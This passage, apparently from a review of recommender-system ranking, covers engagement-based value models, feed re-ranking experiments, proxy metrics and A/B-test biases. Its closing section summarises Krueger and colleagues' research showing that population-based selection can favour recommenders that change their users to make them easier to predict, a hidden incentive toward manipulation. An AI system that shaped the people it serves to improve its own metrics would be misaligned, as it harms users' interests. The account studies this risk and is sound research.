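To compare the formulas, Li and Gao trained a model similar to X's 2023 ranker to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They adjusted the simulation until its reply counts resembled those in the election data. In the adjusted simulation, low-credibility posts received 22% of the exposure of all posts with a credibility label, close to their 21% share on X. Li and Gao then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts through each formula 100 times.

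The gate shifted the difference in average exposure by 38 views per post in favour of mainstream sources. For comparison, a post with a median score received about 101 views. Halving the reply weight instead shifted the difference by 1.5 views per post in favour of low-credibility sources.

Li and Gao also tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74% of them favoured low-credibility sources more than the original weights did. Only 1% achieved at least half of the gate's effect, and none reached 80%. The most successful combination put all the weight on quotes, which would produce a very different feed. Among combinations that kept the ranking close to X's published one, the best achieved 24% of the gate's effect.

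Applying the weights that X published in August 2026 for these actions made almost no difference. The exposure gap moved by 0.8 views, with a standard error of 0.71, so the change could easily be chance. The order of posts was nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The test left out the other predictions in the August formula, such as copied links, blocks and reports.

Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero achieved only 7% of the gate's effect, apparently because replies already supplied most of the score. In one sample, low-credibility posts had an average predicted reply chance of 24%, which at a weight of 13.5 contributed about 3.2 points to an average score of 3.9.

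These results suggest that the formula of a value model can matter more than its weights. A platform can search thousands of weights and still miss an improvement that a different formula would provide. However, the size of the improvement depends on how the simulation assigns exposure. The simulation gives each post exposure in proportion to its score, while a real feed positions posts by the order of their scores. A gate that shrinks low scores can therefore shift exposure in the simulation even when it doesn't change the order.

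Two of Li and Gao's other results are also reasons for caution. When they held total exposure constant, the strictest thresholds reduced the low-credibility share by about 8%, from roughly 44% to 41% of all exposure. A placebo gate based on likes and reposts had an effect 12 views smaller than the real gate's, which suggests that it still achieved about two-thirds of the main result. Much of the benefit may therefore come from penalising posts with low predicted engagement of any kind.

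The gate doesn't identify false claims either. Li and Gao examined 851 posts that had Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checks. The note writers had rated nearly all of these posts as misleading. The posts got less of their engagement from quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would demote them slightly less. Adding a text classifier made it possible to demote misleading posts too, but the researchers trained it on only 400 examples.

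Epstein and colleagues' findings point to a reason. A reply takes more effort than a like, even when it is an angry rebuttal. If people reply to argue with false or infuriating posts, a gate based on replies could help those posts spread.

The simulation can't settle this because it gives each post one set of predictions for everyone, whereas X makes separate predictions for each viewer. It therefore can't show how the feed would change for someone who reads a lot but never replies. It also doesn't retrain the ranker or let authors change what they write. Li and Gao argue that replies are harder to fake in bulk than likes, but authors could still write posts designed to provoke them, as many already do. Li and Gao also found that the gate doesn't reduce engagement, but they based this on predicted behaviour, so it needs a live test.

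### Re-ranking the feeds of real users

Several research teams have reordered real X feeds without X's help, using browser extensions that intercept posts and rearrange them before the user sees them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes down some users' feeds and added more such posts to other users' feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds were left unchanged for the first three.

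People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale than people with unchanged feeds. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger fell by 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer of these posts and rose by 5 when they saw more, though these emotional effects had faded by the final survey.

The 2024 paper found no significant effect on engagement. But in the later published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* and ScienceBlog. ScienceBlog also reports that they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw.

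*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment, found a different result for time spent. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit for six months around the same election. One ranking moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down posts with insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible outlets with a range of political views.

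Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time, almost any change by outsiders should have reduced it. The increase is only about 20 seconds a day, but it suggests that X's outer loop had missed less divisive feeds that held attention at least as well.

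With the new feeds, an index of users' positive experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among people who received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The rankings that added these posts also replaced some posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility between parties without a significant fall in the index.

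The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. The experiment also couldn't measure how authors would adapt if everyone's feed changed, as publishers did on Facebook.

### Whether people return by choice

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that what people do is better evidence than what they say in surveys. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time with the engagement-ranked feed than with the chronological one, according to Milli and colleagues.

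An independent experiment partly supports this argument. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made them 5 percentage points less likely to cut back on X. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on life satisfaction.

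Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, but it was X's default, so this isn't strong evidence that they preferred it. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The algorithm therefore still affects what people see if they later choose the chronological feed.

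People may not notice a mismatch with their values, either. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' study thought X's selections slightly matched their values, but the measured match was negative on average. The 19 values may also leave out things people enjoy about the feed, such as humour or breaking news.

People can also choose things now that don't bring them back later, which economists describe as having inconsistent preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

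At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that a platform can improve retention by using surveys about individual posts in its ranking. If so, a company that judges its feed by whether people return has a commercial reason to ask them what they want to see.

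## Choosing a test metric when the outcome takes months

A company that wants people to keep coming back could launch only the ranking changes that make them do so. In practice it can rarely tell which changes those are. The effect of one change on retention is usually too small to detect in an ordinary test, and it may take months to appear. Companies therefore judge most changes by something else. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal:

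| Level | Time span | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goals for the company or a team | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue |
| Comparison with a holdout group | 6–12 months | Changes in daily users, views and content quality |
| Launch test | 1–2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and content quality |
| Value model | Each request | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

The launch test decides which versions users get, but it is too short to measure most of what the company's goals are about.

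### How many users a test needs

Suppose half of an app's users open it on a given day, and a team wants to know whether a new ranking raises that share. Two random groups of users will differ slightly by chance even if the ranking has no effect. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2σ²/n), where n is the number of users in each group and σ² is the variance of the outcome between users.

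By convention, a result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The 80% is the test's statistical power. Solving for n gives the rule

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) uses the same calculation for tests at Netflix. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, σ² is 0.25. For a 1% relative improvement, from 50% to 50.5%, δ is 0.005, so the test needs about 160,000 users per group. Detecting a 0.1% improvement takes about 16 million per group, because an effect one tenth the size requires 100 times as many users.

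Many useful changes are this small. Pinterest's model for choosing weights raised successful sessions by 0.13%, and the first version of YouTube's learned formula raised its satisfaction metric by 0.21%. The median test in the Netflix programme that Chou analysed had about five million users per group. In the example above, groups of that size would be enough to detect a relative change of about 0.18%.

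A company can run larger or longer tests, or count only the users whose screens the change affected. But even the largest platforms have a limited number of users to divide among their tests, and a bigger test doesn't make a slow effect appear sooner.

### Why correlation between users misleads

The usual solution is a proxy metric such as clicks or time spent. People who click a lot are more likely to be using the service next year, but that doesn't necessarily mean that a change that increases clicks will improve retention.

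That correlation compares different people, whereas a launch decision depends on what happens when the ranking changes for the same people. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as the standard counterexample. Heavy clickers may buy more than other users, but making headlines more enticing can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

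Past A/B tests provide better evidence. Each test supplies one data point: the tested change's effect on the proxy and on the long-run outcome. A proxy is useful if changes that raised it also tended to raise the outcome.

Even these data can mislead, because the same users supply both measurements. If chance puts a few more heavy users in the group with the new version, clicks and retention will both look higher there, even if the new version did nothing. In terms of covariance, which is correlation before scaling,

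measured covariance = covariance of true effects + (2/n) × covariance between users

Suppose the true effects on clicks and retention have a covariance of −1, so changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention, while the covariance of clicks and retention across users is +2 million. With one million users per group, the measured covariance is −1 + 4 = +3, and clicks look like a good proxy for retention. With ten million, it is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, which has the correct sign. Running more tests with one million users per group would not correct the sign, because it would only give a more precise estimate of +3.

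Bibaut and colleagues found this bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each test to one million users, the apparent relationship between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. They corrected for this by estimating the covariance of the two metrics across users from a very large sample and subtracting its contribution, which reduced the median bias by about 63%.

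### Building a proxy from 300 tests

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google built a proxy for daily active users on a large recommendation system. The team began with about 300 30-day tests and used average daily users in the last seven days of each test as the long-run outcome.

For every test, they calculated the percentage change in each candidate metric. To measure the noise, they divided the users into about 100 random groups and looked at how much the change varied between them. A proxy is then a weighted average of the changes:

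Z = Σ ω_m X_m

Here X_m is the percentage change in metric m, and the weights ω_m are zero or more and add up to 1. The team reversed the sign of metrics for which a decrease is good, such as page abandonment.

Each possible set of weights received two scores. Sensitivity is the share of past tests in which the resulting proxy changed significantly. Directionality is the correlation, across tests, between the change in the proxy and the long-run change in daily users. Among 70 candidate metrics, those that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The number of daily active users early in the test best predicted the long-run figure but was the least sensitive.

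The team therefore looked for the Pareto front, the set of proxies that nobody can improve on one score without losing on the other. Imagine three proxies:

| | Sensitivity | Correlation with long-run daily users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.7 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 |
| C | 25% | 0.5 |

B beats C on both scores, so C drops out. A and B both stay, because A is better aligned and B is more sensitive. To find the actual Pareto front, the team divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and had a program search each band for the weights with the highest correlation. People then chose one proxy from the front, based on the proxies' statistical properties and their own knowledge of the product. The result is a weighted sum, like a value model, and someone still has to decide how to trade one aim for another.

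The team checked the chosen proxy on more than 500 later tests over six months. It changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. In tests where the long-run count of daily users changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count. The proxy and the long-run count never moved significantly in opposite directions in these tests, although Zito and colleagues have seen such conflicts in under 1% of tests in other analyses.

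This is a large practical gain, but the "long-run" outcome is only the fourth week of a test. The proxy always got the direction right, but only among tests where the change in daily users was large enough to detect, which are the easiest to get right. Zito and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has trouble separating correlated effects from correlated noise. They refit the proxy every five or six months in case the relationship changes.

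### Matching the proxy to the size of the test

A second Google team, which included two of the same researchers, dealt with the noise directly. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-run outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in the test, and signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from one test to another. Noise shrinks as the test grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. With invented numbers:

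| | r | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (noise/signal = 1 in the small test) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Videos finished (noise/signal = 8 in the small test) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

A team with few users should use clicks as its test metric, even though clicks are less closely tied to retention than finished videos are. With 16 times as many users, it should switch to finished videos.

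The researchers tried this on 307 tests of a recommendation system, combining three metrics with weights that depended on each test's size. On tests they had set aside, their proxy scored 0.30 for quality, against 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that a proxy points in the right direction is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. For a quality of 0.30 that is about 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This figure includes the many tests with tiny effects, where a wrong guess does little harm, but it still suggests that each launch decision is much less certain than the record of significant results implies.

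Some companies can observe the outcome they care about, their north-star metric, but can't measure it precisely. Chou recommends that they use a weighted average of the estimated effects on that metric and on a proxy. In a Netflix programme with 15 tests, the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive. At five million users per group, the best mix gave 52% of the weight to clicks and 48% to plays. Below about two million users, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went to plays.

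In Chou's simulations, a team that looked only at the proxy launched more useless changes as its tests grew, because a bigger test is better at detecting an effect on clicks, even when the change has no effect on plays.

### Effects that reverse after the test would have ended

A proxy fitted to month-long tests can't account for behaviour that takes a year to change. Facebook once tested sending some people only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, and a team that stopped there would have concluded that notifications were worth the annoyance. But Facebook ran the test for a year, and these people's use gradually recovered. By the end, they were using Facebook more than people who got the normal number of notifications, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The team attributed this to the long time people took to form the habit of opening the app without a prompt.

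Instagram used to choose notifications by predicting who would click, but some of those people would have opened the app anyway. It later switched to predicting how much extra activity each notification would cause. Meta (2022) reports that this allowed Instagram to send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

Demoting low-quality posts can have a similar delayed benefit. In one experiment, Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and post views were up about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users, Cunningham and colleagues report. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and overtook the holdout group's only by three months.

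In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer explained why such evidence rarely wins an argument inside a company. He told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now when "nobody knows what actually will be good in two years". For instance, when sessions fell in Facebook's first "bad for the world" test, the team could not know whether they would recover.

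We can't tell from these cases how often effects reverse, because people are more likely to talk about a surprising reversal than about a first result that held up. In other experiments the effect has grown over time without changing direction. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, and after ten days their time on the site was down 3% and still falling. In similar experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The feeds may have differed in other ways, so the longer test may not explain the whole gap. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

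The chronological experiments are strong evidence that platforms' usual ranking keeps people on the site longer. They are weaker evidence about the effects of ranking by engagement alone, because the usual ranking also included quality terms. In 2020 the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

### Why winning tests overstate their gains

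Companies launch the versions that win their tests, and some versions win by luck. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) cites reports from large technology companies that only 10–20% of ideas succeed. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, of which 15 work and 85 do nothing. With 80% power, 12 of the good ideas will win. About two of the useless ones will too, because the usual threshold lets 2.5% of them through as apparent improvements, so one winner in seven is useless. With 20% power, only three good ideas win, along with the same two useless ones, so two winners in five are useless.

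Even real improvements look bigger than they are, because a version is more likely to win when chance has added to its result. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of the true effect is

measured effect × signal / (signal + noise)

where signal and noise are again variances. When the two are equal, a measured gain of 0.3% corresponds to an expected true gain of 0.15%.

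This bias is called the winner's curse. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that it shrinks as each test gets larger but not as the number of tests grows. The bias can also make a poor proxy look better than a good one when a team adds up the past retention gains from the tests each proxy would have approved, only because the poor proxy's errors are correlated with the errors in retention.

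Their remedy is to pick the winning version with one group of users and measure its gain with another. They split each test's users into, say, ten parts, choose the winner using nine of them, and measure its effect on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been used for measurement, then average the results.

Netflix applied this method to 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch. Adding up the winners' measured gains exaggerated the benefit of every rule. After the correction, a rule based on a new proxy still produced an estimated 33% more improvement in the north-star metric than the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the change was easy to make.

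Holdout groups provide a similar check on everything a team has launched. Suppose 20 launches each showed a gain of 0.2% in their own tests, for a total of about 4%. If users with all 20 changes are only 2% more active than a holdout group without them, the launch tests overstated the total gain. Selection may be one reason. Some of the changes may also have had overlapping effects, or users may have lost interest once the novelty wore off.

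A holdout can also test the proxy itself. If launches have raised the proxy well above its level in the holdout group but haven't done the same for daily active users, the team has been improving the wrong thing. Zito and colleagues say the best tool they have found for validating a proxy is a long-running holdout that covers every launch based on it. However, such a holdout can't reveal effects that spread from one group of users to another.

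### When people stay longer than they want to

Even perfectly measured behaviour might not reflect what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest wishes someone would take it away. The paper's model assumes that the platform wants to make users happy but can see only what they do.

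In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as the user's welfare. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. At first, each item is worth v on average to the reflective self. After each item, this self still wants more with probability q; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

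The impulsive self responds to each item with probability p, and when it does, the person moves on to the next item automatically. Only when it doesn't respond can the reflective self choose to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly anticipates how much time the impulsive self will waste. These assumptions lead to

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

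value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those that followed after they had had enough. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Items unwanted | Session length | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
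| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |
| More satisfying | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

The second and fourth feeds look the same in an A/B test of session length. Both raise it from 11 items to 14, but one makes a visit much less valuable and the other makes it more valuable. Retention is also the same, because a visit to either feed is still worth something and the person keeps coming back. With the third feed, a visit would last 19 items, but its value is negative, so the person stays away altogether. As a platform makes its feed more tempting, its metrics improve until the value of a visit turns negative and people quit, which is how the model explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

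In this model, temptation can't increase the number of visits, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If habit or a notification can also lead someone to open it, return visits could rise while welfare falls, which would make retention a misleading metric as well as a slow one.

In the model, tempting content can also be good. Some items appeal to both selves, as a salad might at the party, and the effect of features such as autoplay depends on what the platform is showing. The model doesn't show how common each case is, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect even small amounts of other data to find out which kind of content they are promoting.

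### What platform staff say works

Such data can come from surveys or quality ratings. Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after the workshop with staff from seven platforms, where participants debated 20 propositions about ranking. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with a chronological feed, and that a platform can raise it further by adding other signals.

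The participants were less confident about how to set the weights. Finding the combination of weights that maximises retention would take many large, long experiments, so companies can try only a small part of the range. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because users differ in ways the data don't capture. The participants had no agreed method, but their rule of thumb was that actions involving more time, effort or intention, such as a long comment or a bookmark, matter more for retention than quick ones.

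Participants generally believed that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention. They meant quality scores that are the same for every user, such as whether a headline is clickbait or a site is full of advertisements. The Facebook and YouTube reversals described above are the main public evidence for this belief. Quality and predicted engagement often conflict, especially for posts about politics and health, so the launch test shows the drop in engagement from adding quality terms but may end before retention improves.

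Five of the seven platforms already used predicted answers to surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though other survey models were not, and that the wording of the question mattered. The authors knew of no clear public evidence for the link to retention, so the claim relies on reports from people who had seen private experiments.

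Simple ways to reject a post also helped. Facebook trained a model on people's use of the small "X" that hides a post, then added the model's predictions to the ranking. The share of people who called posts worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

Ranking changes typically shifted measures of well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in each group, the survey could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.018 standard deviations, based on the power formula.

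That rules out a large average effect on the people surveyed, but a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

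## How the loops interact: a field experiment and a simulation

The models inside a recommender usually keep training during an A/B test, although the test compares two versions as if each stayed the same. People's behavior under the new version becomes training data, and the retrained models change what people see. A brief change can therefore keep affecting feeds after it ends, and a test can affect users who never got the new version.

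### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant b to the ranking score of the reminder clips:

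score = usual score + b

The boost made a clip more likely to reach the feed but didn't guarantee it a place. Once a clip had appeared, the boost switched off for that user, so nobody got more than one boosted clip. The average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most 0.25% of a day's recommendations.

The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. About 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder. In the control group, 2.3% also got one, because a clip could still rank high enough without the boost.

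During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time in the app late at night than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, but those weekly estimates are borderline statistically significant. The evidence for a lasting effect is much stronger for late-night use.

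Two checks suggest that the extra use came through the video feed. The treatment had no measurable effect on people who never opened the app in the small hours that week. It also did not change time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't select.

If the boost affected only the people who saw a reminder because of it, about 16% of the treatment group, it raised their late-night use by 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, so Luo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the recommender.

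### Forced exploration

A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities shows that person few celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Luo and colleagues argue that the boost broke this cycle by adding a video that the system would otherwise have filtered out of the feed. They call this "forced exploration". The user's response entered the training data, and the retrained system then recommended more videos of related kinds.

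Their mathematical model shows how a short campaign could have a lasting effect. Let m₀ be the system's estimate of a user's interest in a category, on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ the user's true interest. On average, new data move the estimate to

m = m₀ + ω(θ − m₀)

where ω is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The model assumes that changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform changes them only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

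Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true interest is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary browsing, with ω = 0.1, moves the estimate by only 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. The campaign, with ω = 0.5, moves it by 0.20, and the category's share of the feed rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and stays there after the boost ends. The threshold is a simplification, since the researchers couldn't observe how the platform decides when to update.

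The best evidence for this account is how treated users' recommendations differed from the control group's over the next eight weeks. The share of games videos was 3.9% higher and the share of anime 2.5% higher, while videos about books had a 2.4% lower share and those about cars a 1.8% lower share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. During those eight weeks the same ranking rule applied to both groups, so the difference must have come from the users' behaviour or from what the system had learned about them.

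The clips might simply have advertised celebrity content. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from what people chose to watch:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The share of videos played rose in almost every category. The rise had no clear link to celebrity content, although advertising should have made people especially willing to play videos related to celebrities. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

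Other results fit less well with the idea that the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's own share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games. The researchers expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are within the margin of error.

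People who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, and the system could have learned from the new habit. In that case, the inner loop would still have learned from data the campaign created, but the campaign would have changed people's behaviour rather than revealed an existing taste. Giving some treated users recommendations based only on their records from before the campaign could help tell these explanations apart, but Luo and colleagues report no such test.

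There is weak evidence that the reminders worked as intended for some people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, a result just short of statistical significance. Overall, though, the campaign failed at its stated purpose, and launch reviewers who looked only at engagement would have called it a success. The researchers suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to find interests their systems have missed, but they acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of helping people use the app less.

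### When both groups train the same model

The platform trained its recommender on data from treated and control users together, so the campaign may have changed the control group's feeds as well. Luo and colleagues expect that this shrank the measured difference, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds. In other tests, shared training data could make the better version score worse than the alternative.

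Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day in an app. A new version shows them more new uploads. Many of these are poor, which reduces their time in the app by a minute a day, but users' reactions show which ones are good, and recommending those adds four minutes.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version used by everyone | 60 min | 63 min | +3 min |
| A/B test with shared training data | 64 min | 63 min | −1 min |

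In the test, users of the old version get the good uploads without sitting through the poor ones. The new version scores a minute lower than the old one, even though launching it would add three minutes.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this distortion "symbiosis bias" and found signs of it in a test on a large global recommender. The new version promoted recent content, and the company assigned whole countries to one version or the other. In countries with the old version, people engaged more with recent content if their country's viewing overlapped more with that of countries on the new version. The overlap made almost no difference in countries with the new version. This is a correlation between countries, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

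Tests of value-model weights have the same problem. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a viewer will finish a video and the predicted time they will spend on it. A version with a higher weight on time shows more long videos. The shared log then contains more long videos, which can change the models' predictions for both groups.

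Si's remedy is to train a separate model for each version on the shared log, but to give every row a multiplier:

multiplier for the new version's model = q / p

multiplier for the old version's model = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of users on the new version, and q is another small model's estimate of the chance that a row like this one came from the new version.

Suppose each version has half the users, and long videos make up 60% of what the new version shows and 40% of what the old one shows. A row about a long video then has a 60% chance of coming from the new version, so it gets a weight of 1.2 in training the new version's model and 0.8 in training the old one's. For short videos, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2. Half the rows in the pooled log are about long videos, but after weighting, each model trains on the mix its own version would have produced, while still using every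 row.

Si simulated 100 tests of a small weight change, with 1.28 million users in each:

| Training method | Average error in the effect on viewing time | Spread of results between tests |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | −0.059 | 0.009 |
| No retraining during the test | −0.047 | 0.008 |
| Each model trained only on its own group | +0.008 | 0.042 |
| Shared log with multipliers | −0.005 | 0.012 |

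The multipliers nearly eliminated the bias without the large spread that comes from splitting the data. But when Si used them to compare two identical versions, a standard significance test falsely found a difference in the share of short videos in 45% of simulations, instead of the expected 5%. The false alarm rate was 94% with split data and 4% with the shared model. Two separately trained models can end up different by chance, and the usual standard error doesn't account for this.

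*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tried a simpler approach on a live advertising system. It kept the shared log but removed the old model's rows where the new model would have ranked the chosen advertisement much lower or bid much less for it. Click rates and costs were closer to those of a model free of interference than with either a fully shared log or a split one. How strictly to filter depended on the setting.

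Even a test without the data problem would not measure how creators respond to a full launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that changes to ranking objectives or loss weights at Roblox, a gaming platform, showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. They argue that small tests favour the existing version, which supplies most of the training data and shapes what creators make. This bias is the opposite of the winner's curse, which inflates the measured gains of winning versions. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, so we can't tell which bias is usually larger.

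### How selection can reward changing the users

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads to such changes that nobody asked for.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a recommender for changing its users. A news recommender might learn, after each visit, to predict which article a person will click. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the error on that visit, without accounting for who will visit next week or what they will like by then. If a recommendation makes later visits more predictable, that effect isn't counted in the training calculation.

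Suppose a company runs 20 of these recommenders, each with its own users, and regularly replaces the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. By chance, one recommender shows slightly more sport than the others. Sports fans visit more often, other people drift away, and those who remain become more interested in sport. Their clicks are now easier to predict, so this recommender's accuracy rises and the company copies it, including the parameters that led it to favour sport. After many rounds, the surviving recommenders are those that changed their users in this way. Each was trained only to predict the next click, but the company chose which ones to copy using accuracy measured after the users had changed.

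This procedure is a form of population-based training, which trains many models at once and at intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Krueger and colleagues tested it on a very simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
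| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. A program trained only on its immediate reward should therefore learn to defect, and will then get −0.5 every round, whereas steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperating corresponds to changing the users, because it lowers the current reward and raises the next one.

Programs trained without selection almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate if the population was large and selection was frequent. The researchers found the same pattern in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made the next round easier.

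Selection had this effect even when it acted after every round and used only the latest reward. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to be in better conditions when its reward is measured. Selection can therefore favour an action that lowers reward now and raises it later, without comparing the loss with the gain.

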